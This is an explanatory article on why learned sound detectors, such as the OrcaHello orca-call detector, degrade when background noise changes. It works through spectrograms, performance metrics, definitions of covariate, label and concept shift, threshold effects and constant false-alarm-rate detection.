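# Covariate shift in acoustic detection: why detectors trained in one noise environment fail in another

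## How a learned sound detector works

A learned sound detector is a program that decides whether each short stretch of a recording contains a certain kind of sound, such as a whale's call, a spoken command or the rotors of a drone. It learns the rule for this decision from recordings in which people have marked the wanted sound. Engineers adjust the program until its answers agree with the marks. They then use it in other places and seasons and with other microphones, where the background noise is rarely the same as in those recordings. When the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input does not, statisticians call the change covariate shift, and it often makes detectors perform worse.

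OrcaHello is one such detector, used in Puget Sound near Seattle to find the calls of southern resident killer whales. Mongabay's *AI tool listens for endangered orcas in real time* (2026) reports that this population had 76 animals at the end of 2025. Orcasound, an open-source network, runs the hydrophones (underwater microphones) at seven locations. According to Orcasound's *OrcaHello*, small computers upload the sound in ten-second pieces, and a neural network scores overlapping two-second windows. When the scores are high enough, the system e-mails experts on whale calls, who confirm or reject the detection. If the Port of Seattle is driving piles when a call is confirmed, an expert asks it to pause until the whales have passed.

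*OrcaHello SRKW Detector V1*, Orcasound's published description of the network, reports that most of the training sound came from the hydrophone at Orcasound Lab. The conditions at that hydrophone are therefore roughly the detector's source domain, the conditions in which its training sound was recorded. Any other conditions in which people use the detector are a target domain.

### From sound wave to log-mel spectrogram

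A microphone turns changes in pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures the voltage thousands of times a second. The resulting list of numbers is the waveform. OrcaHello uses 20,000 samples a second, which can represent frequencies up to half that rate, 10,000 Hz.

Few detectors use the waveform as it stands. *ZoionNET* (2026), on a low-power detector for elephants, monkeys and other animals, gives the usual reason: what separates one sound from another is how the energy spreads over the frequencies and how that spread changes in time, and the single samples show neither. So software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and computes the strength of each frequency in each frame. For frame m and frequency number k, the calculation is

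X(m, k) = Σ x[n + mH] · w[n] · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1

where x holds the samples, N is the length of a frame, H is the step from one frame to the next, and w fades the edges of the frame. The squared size of X(m, k) is the power at that time and frequency. Laid out with time along one side and frequency along the other, the powers form a picture, the spectrogram. OrcaHello's frames last 128 milliseconds and start 12.8 milliseconds apart, so four seconds of sound give a picture 312 columns wide.

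The next step merges neighbouring frequencies into bands of equal width on the mel scale, a scale of perceived pitch. A common approximation is mel = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. On this scale, a band near 5,000 Hz covers about six times as many hertz as a band near 200 Hz. The scale is based on human hearing, so it isn't necessarily suited to whales or birds, but the review *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) finds that it is still widely used to tell species apart at audible frequencies.

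Most designers then convert the power E in each band to decibels, L = 10 · log₁₀(E/E₀), where E₀ is a fixed reference power. The result is the log-mel spectrogram. The logarithm compresses the wide range of powers and turns multiplication into addition, so if a microphone picks up everything at a quarter of the power, every value in the spectrogram falls by about 6 dB.

Designers fit these steps to the animal. For the flight calls of birds migrating at night, Lostanlen, Salamon and colleagues used 150-millisecond clips and 128 mel bands, all above 2,000 Hz (*Robust sound event detection in bioacoustic sensor networks*, 2019). To detect right whale upcalls from a buoy, Hyer, Anderson and colleagues used three-second clips, kept only about 50 to 300 Hz, and did not use the mel scale (*Robust real-time detection of right whale upcalls using neural networks*, 2025). Noise outside the chosen range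 barely reaches the network, so the detector can receive little noise even in a place that sounds loud to a person.

### How noise changes the picture

Decibels do not add. Powers do, at least on average and for sounds from independent sources, so two sounds of L₁ and L₂ decibels make together

L = 10 · log₁₀(10^(L₁/10) + 10^(L₂/10)).

A 50 dB sound has 100,000 times the reference power, and a 46 dB sound has about 39,800 times. Their powers add to about 139,800 times the reference, which is 51.5 dB.

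Suppose the 50 dB sound is a bird's call and the 46 dB sound is the background in the same band. The spectrogram then has a value of 51.5 dB where the call lies and 46 dB around it, so the call stands out by 5.5 dB. If the background rises by 10 dB, to 56 dB, the value where the call lies becomes 57.0 dB, and the same call stands out by only 1 dB.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the wanted sound divided by the power of the background, usually expressed in decibels. In the example, it drops from +4 dB to −6 dB. The ratio depends on the frequency band used to measure it, so Hyer and colleagues report theirs for 50 to 225 Hz.

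A 10 dB change is ordinary. Lostanlen and colleagues used recorders in the countryside near Ithaca, New York, to measure the sound level in two frequency bands where insects sing. The median level fell by about 10 dB between 8 p.m. and midnight as the insects went quiet.

### From picture to decision

The spectrogram goes into a neural network, usually a convolutional one, which slides small filters across the picture and passes the results on to further filters. The basic network of Lostanlen and colleagues has three such layers, with 24, 24 and 48 filters of five by five cells. A fourth layer condenses their output into a vector z of 64 numbers. Such a vector is an embedding: the network's internal representation of the clip. The last layer turns it into a score between 0 and 1,

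y = σ(b + Σ w(n) · z(n)), with σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)),

in which the 64 weights w(n) and the constant b stay fixed once training is over. OrcaHello's network is much larger, but it ends in the same way, with a vector of 512 numbers from which the last layer computes a probability for "call" and one for "no call".

The weights are fixed after training, so anything that moves the embedding along the direction of the weight vector w changes the score, whether it is a whale or a passing boat.

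Embeddings are also useful without the network's own classifications. *bacpipe* (2026) presents a software package that computes them with a range of published networks, so that biologists can sort large archives of sound. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) describes a simple classifier for recordings from an African savanna. It is fitted to the 1,024-number embedding that BirdNET, a widely used network for bird sounds, computes from three seconds of audio. Only the classifier in such a detector is new, since BirdNET's developers had already trained the rest on whatever recordings they had.

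To train the network, engineers show it clips with known answers and compute a penalty for each, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. For a clip that contains a call, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. An algorithm then slightly adjusts all the weights, in both the filters and the last layer, to lower the average penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times. OrcaHello was trained on "call" segments that people had confirmed and annotated, and on "no call" examples of ocean noise, boats and other animals. Because the penalty is averaged over clips, the conditions that supply most of the clips have the most influence on the result.

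A person chooses the threshold after training. One common method is to run the trained network on clips known to contain no call and set the threshold at the score that only one clip in a hundred exceeds. Another is to use 0.5, as Orcasound does for each window, though it also requires three windows to pass before a recording counts as a detection. These rules can change without retraining the network. In February 2026, an OrcaHello developer, akashmjn (2026), proposed three-second windows and a different way of combining their scores in *Inference v1 PR 1/n*, while keeping the old weights.

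Either way, the threshold depends on an expectation of how high empty clips will score, which comes from the noise in particular places. Orcasound advises users to calibrate the threshold for their own environment.

### Measures of performance

With its published settings, OrcaHello starts a new window every second, or 3,600 an hour at each hydrophone. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten of those windows contain a call, and the detector reports nine of them along with 36 of the 3,590 windows without a call.

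The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of clips with an event that the detector reports, here 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clips without an event that it reports anyway, here 1%. Precision is the share of all reports that are correct, here nine out of 45, or 20%. A 1% false-alarm rate can still leave the experts rejecting four out of five reports, because clips without calls are so much more common than clips with them. If the whales called ten times as often, precision would rise to about 72% with no change in the detector.

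Plain accuracy, the share of all clips that the detector classifies correctly, is of little use here. The detector in the example scores 99.0%, but a program that never reported anything would score 99.7%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the detection rate and the share of empty clips for which the detector correctly reports nothing. On this measure, the detector scores 94.5% and the other program 50%.

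All of these depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. It is the probability that a random clip with an event scores higher than a random clip without one, so it is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Lostanlen and colleagues instead use the area under the curve of precision against detection rate. This also requires no single threshold, but it depends on how common the events are, and its values cannot be compared with AUC values.

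Speech research uses its own measure, the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript divided by the number of words the speaker said. It can exceed 100% if the program inserts enough words.

Ghani, Baier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Twelve quick tips for applying deep learning to animal sounds* that which measure matters depends on the consequences of an error. They would put recall first when monitoring a rare species, and precision first when each alert triggers something expensive. Both arguably matter for a system that can halt work on a building site to protect 76 whales.

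### What a test on held-out clips assumes

Before a detector is used, its developers test it on clips they kept out of training. If these clips are a random sample from some distribution p, the detector's average error on them estimates its average error on all clips from p, as in an opinion poll. With 1,000 independent clips that each contain a call and a true detection rate of 90%, the estimated rate will typically be off by about one percentage point.

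That one point accounts only for chance in which clips were drawn for the test. The estimate applies to future clips only if they come from p, the distribution that the test clips came from. Lostanlen and colleagues call this match a fundamental assumption of conventional machine learning, but they doubt that it holds for networks of recorders, because the background sound varies from place to place even though the calls may sound much the same.

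A test on a random split of one set of recordings will almost certainly miss the problem. Clips recorded a few seconds apart share the same boat noise, rain and microphone, so when some are used for training and others for testing, the detector is tested in conditions it was trained on. Ghani and colleagues warn against such splits and recommend testing on whole sites or periods that were absent from training.

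Splitting recordings by date may still leave similar noise in the training and test sets. Hyer and colleagues trained on four days of recordings from Stellwagen Bank, off Massachusetts, and tested on the next three. They call that test set a "familiar" noise environment because the days were consecutive and the location was the same. They also tested the detector at other sites along the coast. Lostanlen and colleagues had six recorders and always held one out for the final test. A test in a familiar environment is called in-domain, and a test on recordings from other conditions is called out-of-domain.

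### What changes when the detector moves

A simple model of a recording helps to sort the differences between two places:

x = C[m ∗ (h ∗ s + n)]

Here s is the sound as the animal makes it, h is the path to the microphone, n is the background noise, m is the microphone's response, and C is the codec, the software that compresses the audio for storage. The star stands for convolution, which adds up delayed and weighted copies of a sound. Any of these terms can change, and each affects the spectrogram differently.

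Background noise, n, adds power of its own. It differs between places in level, as with the insects of Ithaca, and in spectrum, since the same total power can fall on the frequencies of the call or miss them. It also differs in how it varies over time. A swarm of insects buzzes unchanged for minutes, whereas an approaching vehicle slowly grows louder. Two places with the same average noise level can therefore affect a detector very differently. Steady rain slightly masks every call, while a ferry masks all of them for ten minutes and none for the rest of the hour.

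The path h includes the effects of distance and reverberation. In open surroundings, a call loses about 6 dB with each doubling of distance, and high frequencies fade faster than low ones, so a distant call is duller as well as quieter. Reverberation adds echoes from walls, trees or the seabed, which smear the call in time. It greatly hampers indoor speech recognition, but Lostanlen and colleagues argue that background noise matters more outdoors. This is a premise of their design, and they did not measure the two effects against each other, but it seems reasonable for short calls recorded in open country.

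A less sensitive microphone lowers the call and the noise equally, so log-mel values fall across the whole picture but the SNR stays the same, unless the microphone's own hiss becomes the main noise. A lower sampling rate removes the highest frequencies. Ghani and colleagues caution that a model trained at 48,000 samples a second may not work at 22,000, which captures nothing above 11,000 Hz. Inputs can differ even between recorders of the same type, like the six near Ithaca. The most common log-mel value differed between them by as much as one standard deviation of the pooled data, probably because of their surroundings.

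Several terms often change together. *BirdSet* (Rauch, Schwinger and colleagues, 2024) contains over 6,800 hours of training recordings, typically made by pointing a directional microphone at a singing bird. Its test recordings, over 400 hours, come from fixed microphones that pick up sound from all sides. In the test recordings, the birds are further away, there is more background sound and the microphone is different, so a drop in performance is not enough to tell which change caused it.

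Lossy codecs such as MP3 save space by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice, but a network may have relied on that detail. *Detect birds internals*, the documentation of a BirdNET tool, mentions a warning shown to users who load MP3 or OGG files. The model was trained on lossless audio, so compressed files may lower its recall. Orcasound offers its hydrophone recordings in both lossy and lossless form, so a detector's input can change even when the hydrophone has not moved.

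## What covariate shift is, and whether a change of noise counts as one

The differences between places described so far are physical, such as a different microphone, more insects or a busier shipping lane. Statisticians classify these differences by which part of a probability distribution they change. The classification matters in practice because most methods for repairing a detector assume one kind of change and can fail under another.

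### Three kinds of shift

Let x be the detector's input, whether a whole spectrogram or one number computed from it, and let y be 1 for a clip that contains an event and 0 for a clip that does not. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and there are two ways to write it as a product:

p(x, y) = p(y|x) · p(x) = p(x|y) · p(y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability that a clip with that input contains an event. In the other product, p(y) is how common events are, and p(x|y) is how inputs are distributed among clips with an event, or among clips without one.

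Covariate shift is a change in p(x) that leaves p(y|x) unchanged. Statisticians call an input variable a "covariate", and Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000 in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Label shift is a change in p(y) that leaves p(x|y) unchanged. Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), so the correct answer for the same input changes.

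Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) illustrates covariate shift with smoking. A model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from recent smoking habits, and then a public smoking ban changes how much people smoke. Passive smoking aside, the ban doesn't change the risk for a person with given habits.

A model that had learned p(y|x) exactly would therefore need no correction under covariate shift, but trained models rarely do. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, point out that learning from limited data may favour simple functions, which fit well where training inputs are common and poorly where they are rare. Storkey illustrates this with a straight line fitted to curved data, where the best line for one stretch of the curve fits the next stretch badly. A detector trained in the ordinary way has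 the same weakness, so if inputs that were rare in training become common at the new site, most of its inputs will be ones on which it is least accurate.

Researchers use the term more loosely than these definitions allow. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collects published definitions of covariate shift. Some required p(y|x) to stay fixed, and others specified only a change in the inputs. One, from an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, required p(y|x) to differ.

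### Why audio researchers call noise a covariate shift

Liu, Huang and Wang (2023), in *Advancing Test-Time Adaptation in Wild Acoustic Test Settings*, report that speech researchers typically count new speakers, background noise and accents as covariate shift, since all of them alter the inputs. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, use the term for how different devices and acoustic environments affect bird recordings. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) states that p(y|x) must stay the same, then gives the example of a program that detects COVID-19 from coughs and is used outside the laboratory, where there is background noise.

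The usual reason for treating a change of noise as covariate shift is that noise changes the recording but not its label. For example, in *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise*, Shao, Liao and colleagues (2025) mixed clean recordings of spoken words with the sound of a running tap, an exercise bike or someone doing the dishes. A recording of the word "seven" is still a recording of "seven" after the sound of a tap is added. This seems to fit the definition of covariate shift, although the paper uses the broader term "domain shift".

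The conditional distribution p(y|x) describes the labels of all clips that have the same input value x, so it can change even if every clip keeps its label. Changing the noise moves a clip from one value to another, where it joins a different set of clips, and this can change the mixture of labels at a given value.

### A worked example with one frequency band

Suppose a detector's only feature is the level in one frequency band, and half of all clips contain an event. At the old site, the levels of noise-only clips follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40 dB and a standard deviation of 3 dB, written N(40, 3²). The levels of clips with an event follow N(50, 3²).

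At the new site the noise is 6 dB louder, so noise-only clips average 46 dB. The level of clips with an event rises by much less, because the noise and the event combine by adding their powers, not their decibel levels. The old 50 dB consisted of noise at 40 dB and an event at about 49.5 dB. The same event with 46 dB of noise comes to about 51.1 dB. For simplicity, we assume the standard deviation stays at 3 dB.

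Bayes' rule gives the probability that a clip at level x contains an event:

p(1|x) = p(x|1) · p(1) / [p(x|1) · p(1) + p(x|0) · p(0)]

Since p(1) and p(0) are both one half, they cancel, as does the constant in front of the normal density, leaving only two exponentials. For a clip at 47 dB at the old site, these are exp(−(47 − 50)²/18) = 0.61 for an event and exp(−(47 − 40)²/18) = 0.07 for noise alone, so the probability of an event is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.07) = 0.90. At the new site, the exponentials are 0.39 and 0.95, so the probability is 0.29.

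| Level of the clip | Probability of an event, old site | Probability of an event, new site |
|---|---|---|
| 41 dB | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 44 dB | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 47 dB | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 50 dB | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 53 dB | 1.00 | 0.93 |

At the new site, an event becomes more likely than not at 48.6 dB instead of 45 dB, and its probability rises more slowly with level around that point. No clip's label has changed. A noise-only clip that would have measured 41 dB at the old site measures 47 dB at the new one and still contains no event, but at the old site nine in ten clips at 47 dB contained one. By the definition, this is not covariate shift, because p(y|x) has changed along with p(x).

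### From cause to recording

The numbers are invented, but the result has a general reason. A whale calls, a boat passes, and the two together cause the recording. If n stands for the noise conditions and events are equally likely in all of them, then

p(x|y) = Σ p(x|y, n) · p(n), summed over the noise conditions n.

Changing p(n) changes p(x|y), both for clips with an event and for clips without one. If p(y) is fixed, then by Bayes' rule p(y|x) stays the same only if both densities change by the same factor at each value of x, which is very unlikely. In the example, at 47 dB, the density of event clips falls by about a third while the density of noise-only clips rises fourteenfold.

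Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the process turning a cause into its effect carries no information about how often the cause occurs. If the input causes the label, as smoking causes cancer, a change in p(x) then gives no reason to expect a change in p(y|x), so covariate shift is the natural assumption. But in many tasks the label causes the input. In their example of handwritten digits, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. A program that reads the digit infers the cause from the effect, and the p(y|x) it needs depends on both p(y) and p(x|y). *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) concludes that a conditional distribution should be expected to stay fixed only in the direction from cause to effect.

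Sound detection also works backwards, from a recording to the call that helped to cause it. One could dispute the assumption that cause and process are independent, but we hardly need it for noise. The powers of the call and the background add, which is enough to show that p(x|y) depends on the background.

*Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) gives a more exact condition. Covariate shift can hold even when some inputs are effects of the label, as long as the change of domain does not directly affect those inputs. A change in background noise directly affects the recording, so it does not meet the condition.

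The right name for the change is less clear. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the input causes the label. Where the label causes the input, they count a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed as concept shift. By their definition, a noisier harbour produces concept shift, even though what counts as a whale call has not changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) limits concept shift to cases where p(x) stays the same, so the one-band example, in which both p(x) and p(y|x) change, has no name under its definitions. The broader definition given above, any change in p(y|x), does cover it.

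### When the covariate-shift reading survives

The change becomes a covariate shift if the detector in the example receives a second number, the average background level at the site over the past hour. A clip at 47 dB is then the input (47, 40) at the old site and (47, 46) at the new one. The probabilities of 0.90 and 0.29 no longer conflict, because they belong to different inputs. The same function p(y|x) applies at both sites, and the sites differ only in how often each input occurs.

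This works best if the old site had some loud nights of its own. Suppose the noise there was at 46 dB on one night in ten and at 40 dB on the rest, and that at the new site it is at 46 dB on every other night. A detector that receives only the level of the clip would find that the probability of an event at 47 dB drops from 0.79 to 0.50. With the background level as a second input, the probabilities stay at 0.90 on quiet nights and 0.29 on loud ones, and only the share of loud nights changes. (The calls must also depend on the noise in the same way at both sites. If the animals fall silent in storms at one site and not at the other, p(y|x) moves again.)

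A spectrogram often already shows the background noise level, because a short call fills only a few cells and the cells around it show the background. A network that uses those cells can, in principle, learn one rule for both quiet and loud conditions. This is harder when the sound is a drone hovering throughout the clip, because no part of the spectrogram then shows the background alone.

So whether a change of noise is a covariate shift depends on the choice of features, and even a choice that seems sensible can keep it from being one. Suppose an engineer subtracts the background level and keeps only the difference. Noise-only clips now average 0 dB at both sites, but clips with an event average 10 dB above the background at the old site and only 5.1 dB at the new one. A clip 5 dB above the background contains an event with probability 0.50 at the old site and 0.80 at the new one, so p(y|x)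 still differs between the sites, this time in the opposite direction.

A change of noise can also be treated as covariate shift, at least for practical purposes, when the SNR is high. If clips with an event averaged 80 dB, raising the noise from 40 to 46 dB would barely affect them. The probability of an event would still differ between the two sites for clips between roughly 58 and 65 dB, but fewer than one clip in 10,000 would fall in that range. At other levels, the probability would be nearly the same at both sites, close to 0 or 1. Noise changes the right answer mainly for faint and distant calls, which are often the ones a survey most needs.

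Another defence of calling a change of noise a covariate shift depends on what the label means. If y records what a careful listener marks after hearing the clip, then the recording causes the label, and p(y|x) describes how the listener labels clips. That need not change from site to site, so a change of noise would be a covariate shift when x is the full recording. If y records whether a whale called, the earlier argument applies, because the call causes the recording. The same ambiguity arises in *When Big Data Becomes a Curse* (2026), which uses hydrophone recordings of ships. Its labels come from AIS, the radio system by which ships broadcast their positions, so they show that a ship is nearby but not necessarily that a listener can hear it.

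Even with a listener's labels, the defence covers only a detector that receives everything the listener heard. It is also hard to apply to experiments that add noise after labelling. Shao and colleagues kept the label of the clean recording, as is usual. With enough tap-water noise in the mixture, a listener would no longer report the word "seven", but the label would still record that the speaker said it.

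### The definitions applied to other acoustic changes

A new microphone might record everything 6 dB lower. A clip that used to measure 47 dB now measures 41 dB, and the probability of an event at 41 dB rises from 0.01 to 0.90. No information is lost, since adding 6 dB restores the original measurements, but p(y|x) has changed at most levels. The same is true of any reversible filter. Storkey uses a separate term, domain shift, for cases like this, where the way of measuring changes but the quantity that determines the label stays the same.

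Primus, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Parallel Audio Recordings to Enforce Device Invariance in CNN-based Acoustic Scene Classification*, call differences between recording devices covariate shift, but their demonstration suggests that Storkey's term fits better. They took points in two interleaved half-circles, one for each class, then stretched and rotated a copy of them. A network trained on the original points classified 81.4% of the moved points correctly. Rotation can move points of one class to coordinates that the other class used to occupy, which changes the correct label for those coordinates. Training with matched pairs of original and moved points raised accuracy to 99.9%, as one would expect of a reversible change.

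More frequent calls are the standard case of label shift. If events occur in 80% of clips instead of 50%, and nothing else changes, the probability of an event at 45 dB rises from 0.50 to 0.80. Label shift therefore also changes p(y|x) wherever the two classes overlap, so it cannot be a covariate shift. Label shift no longer fully describes the change if the animals call so often that several calls occur in one clip, because clips with events then sound different and p(x|y) changes too.

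Regional dialects, which Heinrich and colleagues mention among the influences on animal recordings, change how the event sounds but don't affect clips without one. If a bird's song at the new site resembles another species' song at the old one, the same input needs a different label, which is concept shift. If it resembles nothing recorded at the old site, the old data don't show how to label it. Human accents raise the same problem for the classification that Liu and colleagues report. A New Zealander's "pen" can sound like another English speaker's "pin", so the correct transcript for the same sound can change with the accent.

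People also raise their voices in noise (the Lombard effect), so the background changes the event itself. If the events in the one-band example became 3 dB louder in response to the extra 6 dB of noise, clips containing them would average 53.4 dB, and the probability of an event at 47 dB would fall to 0.10, compared with 0.29 for unchanged voices. If they became 6 dB louder, every level would rise by 6 dB, as if the microphone had been turned up. Mixing noise into finished recordings does not reproduce this effect, because the speakers never heard the added noise. Giving the detector the background level as an input helps only if people at the old site also spoke louder on noisy days and the training data include those days.

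The hardest case to fix is a new background sound that resembles the target. Suppose the noise at the new site is no louder than before, but one empty clip in five contains a machine whose level follows the same distribution as the event, N(50, 3²). The probability of an event at 50 dB drops from nearly 1 to 0.83. Only p(x|y) for empty clips has changed, and adding the background level as a second input does not help. A spectrogram might distinguish the machine from the event, and using it as the input would then keep p(y|x) fixed. If the microphone records no difference between the two sounds, no choice of features can keep p(y|x) fixed.

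At a real site, several of these changes usually happen together. *When Big Data Becomes a Curse* considers covariate shift plausible across hydrophone models, background noise and the paths sound takes through the water. But its data cannot separate covariate shift from changes in the labels, in how common the classes are, or in p(y|x).

### Inputs the training data never contained

Covariate shift requires p(y|x) to be the same at both sites, which makes sense only for inputs that can occur at both. The set of inputs that can occur under a distribution is called its support. Outside the support of the training data, p(y|x) is undefined at the old site. *On the Use of Sparse Filtering for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Zennaro and Chen, 2016) therefore defines covariate shift so that training and test inputs must cover the same range of values, and allows only their frequencies to differ.

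This can easily fail for the detector with two inputs. If the noise at the old site always stayed near 40 dB, the input (47, 46) never occurred there. Including the noise level as a second input made the change of noise compatible with covariate shift, but the training data then had no examples from which the detector could learn the probability of 0.29 for that input.

A normal distribution has some density at every level, so in the version with one input the two sites share the same support. But a finite set of recordings may include no examples from parts of that support. A noise-only clip at 55 dB is five standard deviations above the mean at the old site and occurs about once in 3.5 million noise-only clips. At the new site, it is three standard deviations above the mean and occurs about once in 740. A detector trained on 100,000 clips from the old site will almost certainly have learned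 that 55 dB always means an event.

Real spectrograms from the training and new sites can fail to overlap at all. If the training recordings contain sound above 11,000 Hz and the new recorder captures none, every clip from the new site lies outside the support of the training data. Even two clips from the same site are practically never identical, because a spectrogram consists of thousands of numbers. A more detailed input makes it more likely that p(y|x) stays fixed, but less likely that the training data include anything close to a new clip. Condensing the spectrogram into a few features increases the overlap but risks giving the same features to clips that need different answers.

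Importance weighting, which gives more influence to training clips that resemble those at the new site, cannot fill such gaps, because there are no clips to weight. Shared support does not guarantee successful adaptation either. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists several impossibility results that apply even when covariate shift holds. A network returns a score even for an input unlike anything in its training data. That score depends on how its filters happen to respond to sounds outside the training recordings, so a high score is not evidence that the clip contains an event.

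## Wrong thresholds and lost information

More noise can harm a detector in two ways. It can shift the detector's scores, so that a threshold that suited the old site is wrong for the new one. It can also make clips with and without an event more alike, so that no threshold separates them as well as before. Choosing a new threshold fixes only the first problem, and a single figure for the drop in performance usually combines both.

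### Error rates in the one-band example

In the one-band example, noise-only clips average 40 dB at the old site and 46 dB at the noisier new site. Clips with an event average 50 dB at the old site and 51.1 dB at the new one. The standard deviation is 3 dB in all four cases. Suppose the detector reports an event in every clip above 45 dB, the threshold that gives the fewest errors at the old site when half the clips contain an event. At the old site, a noise-only clip causes a false alarm if it is more than 5 dB, or 1.67 standard deviations, above the mean, which happens 4.8% of the time. At the new site, the average noise-only clip is already above 45 dB, so the false-alarm rate rises to 63%.

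| | Old site, 45 dB | New site, 45 dB | New site, 48.6 dB | New site, 51 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 4.8% | 63% | 19% | 4.8% |
| Detection rate | 95% | 98% | 80% | 52% |
| Precision if 1% of clips hold an event | 17% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 9.9% |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With the old threshold, the detection rate goes up. A developer who tested only on clips containing events would conclude that the detector had improved, even though 98 or 99 of every 100 reports in use would be false.

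The AUC falls only from 0.99 to 0.89, because it does not depend on the threshold. If a more sensitive microphone added 20 dB to every clip, the AUC would not change, but the detector would report a detection in nearly every clip.

The average of the two error rates (false alarms and missed events) rises from 4.8% to 33% when the detector moves to the new site. The best threshold there, 48.6 dB, lowers it to 20%. So 13 of the 28 percentage points are threshold loss, and the other 15 are lost separability. This detector receives only the level, and the probability of an event rises steadily with level at both sites, so no rule based on level alone can do better than the best threshold. Reducing the error below 20% requires more information, such as other frequency bands or a longer recording.

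An engineer who has only empty clips from the new site can restore the old false-alarm rate by raising the threshold to 51 dB, but the detector then misses almost half the events. Finding the 48.6 dB threshold also requires knowing something about how loud the events are at the new site, which is harder to learn when events are rare.

Navine, Denton and colleagues (2024) warn in *All Thresholds Barred* that a fixed threshold gives biased counts of bird calls in wildlife surveys, with error rates that may differ between parts of a dataset. In the one-band example, if 1% of clips at the new site contain an event, the detector reports events in 63% of clips. A biologist who corrected this figure with the old site's error rates would estimate that 65% of clips contain an event. Navine and colleagues instead have people check a sample of clips, then use it to estimate how scores are distributed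 with and without a call. They use these distributions to estimate the share of clips with calls at each site.

### Constant false-alarm rate

Radar engineers often require a detector to have a constant false-alarm rate (CFAR). This means that for any fixed threshold, the false-alarm rate is the same in all the noise conditions where the detector might operate. A detector has this property when its scores on noise alone follow the same distribution in all those conditions.

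One common way to achieve this is to compare each measurement with the noise around it. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) describes the cell-averaging version, in which the radar data form a grid of cells. The detector averages the power in M cells near the one it is testing and reports a target if the tested cell exceeds a times that average. If the noise powers are independent and follow an exponential distribution, the usual model, the false-alarm rate is

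P_fa = (1 + a/M)^(−M), so a = M · (P_fa^(−1/M) − 1).

The noise power cancels out, so the engineer can choose the factor a without knowing it. With 56 neighbouring cells, the number used in that work, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand requires a factor of about 7.4. The calculation assumes that the neighbouring cells contain the same noise as the tested cell, so it goes wrong beside a second target or at the edge of a noisier region.

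A fixed factor is a fixed difference in decibels. If the detector in the one-band example measured the background and reported clips more than 5 dB above it, its false-alarm rate would be 4.8% at both sites. Subtracting the background gives a constant false-alarm rate, which depends only on clips without an event, even though it did not make the change of noise a covariate shift. The detection rate still falls from 95% to 52%. A program that ignored the sound and reported 5% of clips at random would also have a constant false-alarm rate, so this property is useful only alongside a test of detection.

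### Why ordinary training does not give a constant false-alarm rate

Diskin, Okun and Wiesel (2022), in *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate*, tested whether neural networks acquire the property by themselves. Each simulated measurement was a list of N numbers,

x = A·1 + σn,

where 1 is a list of ones, n is random noise and σ is the noise scale, somewhere between 0.5 and 1. The detector had to decide whether the amplitude A was zero, without knowing σ. The classical solution, the generalised likelihood-ratio test, estimates the unknown quantities from the data before comparing the two hypotheses. Here it reduces to

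T = (Σx)² / Σx².

Without a target, doubling the noise level σ quadruples both the numerator and the denominator. The score's distribution therefore doesn't depend on σ, and the test has a constant false-alarm rate.

The network received the mean and variance of the numbers, and median-based versions of both, and learned by minimising cross-entropy. At each noise level, its ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies, matched that of the classical test. But with a fixed threshold, the network's false-alarm rate changed markedly with the noise level. The ROC curves don't show this, because the same point on the curve may need a different threshold at each noise level.

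The network had a measure of the noise among its inputs, so it could have learned to divide by it. Diskin, Beer and colleagues (2022), in *CFARnet*, explain why ordinary training gives it no reason to. A network that minimises average error approximates the best detector for an assumed spread of amplitudes and noise levels. For large N, the score of that detector approaches

T + ln(Σx² / (N²σ_A²)),

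where σ_A² is the assumed variance of the amplitude. Doubling the noise scale adds ln 4, or about 1.4, to this score. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms at σ = 0.5 then gives about 2.2% at σ = 1. This is a consequence of minimising the total number of errors, since targets are harder to find in loud noise and it pays to accept more false alarms there.

The same happens in the one-band example if the detector also receives the background level as an input, which makes the change in noise a covariate shift. The rule with the fewest errors then has a false-alarm rate of 4.8% in quiet conditions and about 20% in loud ones. Learning p(y|x) perfectly therefore does not produce a constant false-alarm rate, and a user who needs one has to specify it as a separate requirement.

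Diskin, Okun and Wiesel generated several noise-only examples at each noise scale and added a penalty to the training objective for differences between the score distributions at different scales. This made the network's false-alarm rate nearly constant across noise scales, with almost no loss of accuracy in Gaussian noise. In a harder test, one noise value in ten came from a distribution with ten times the standard deviation. Networks trained with and without the penalty both beat the classical detector designed for Gaussian noise, though the penalised network was slightly less accurate.

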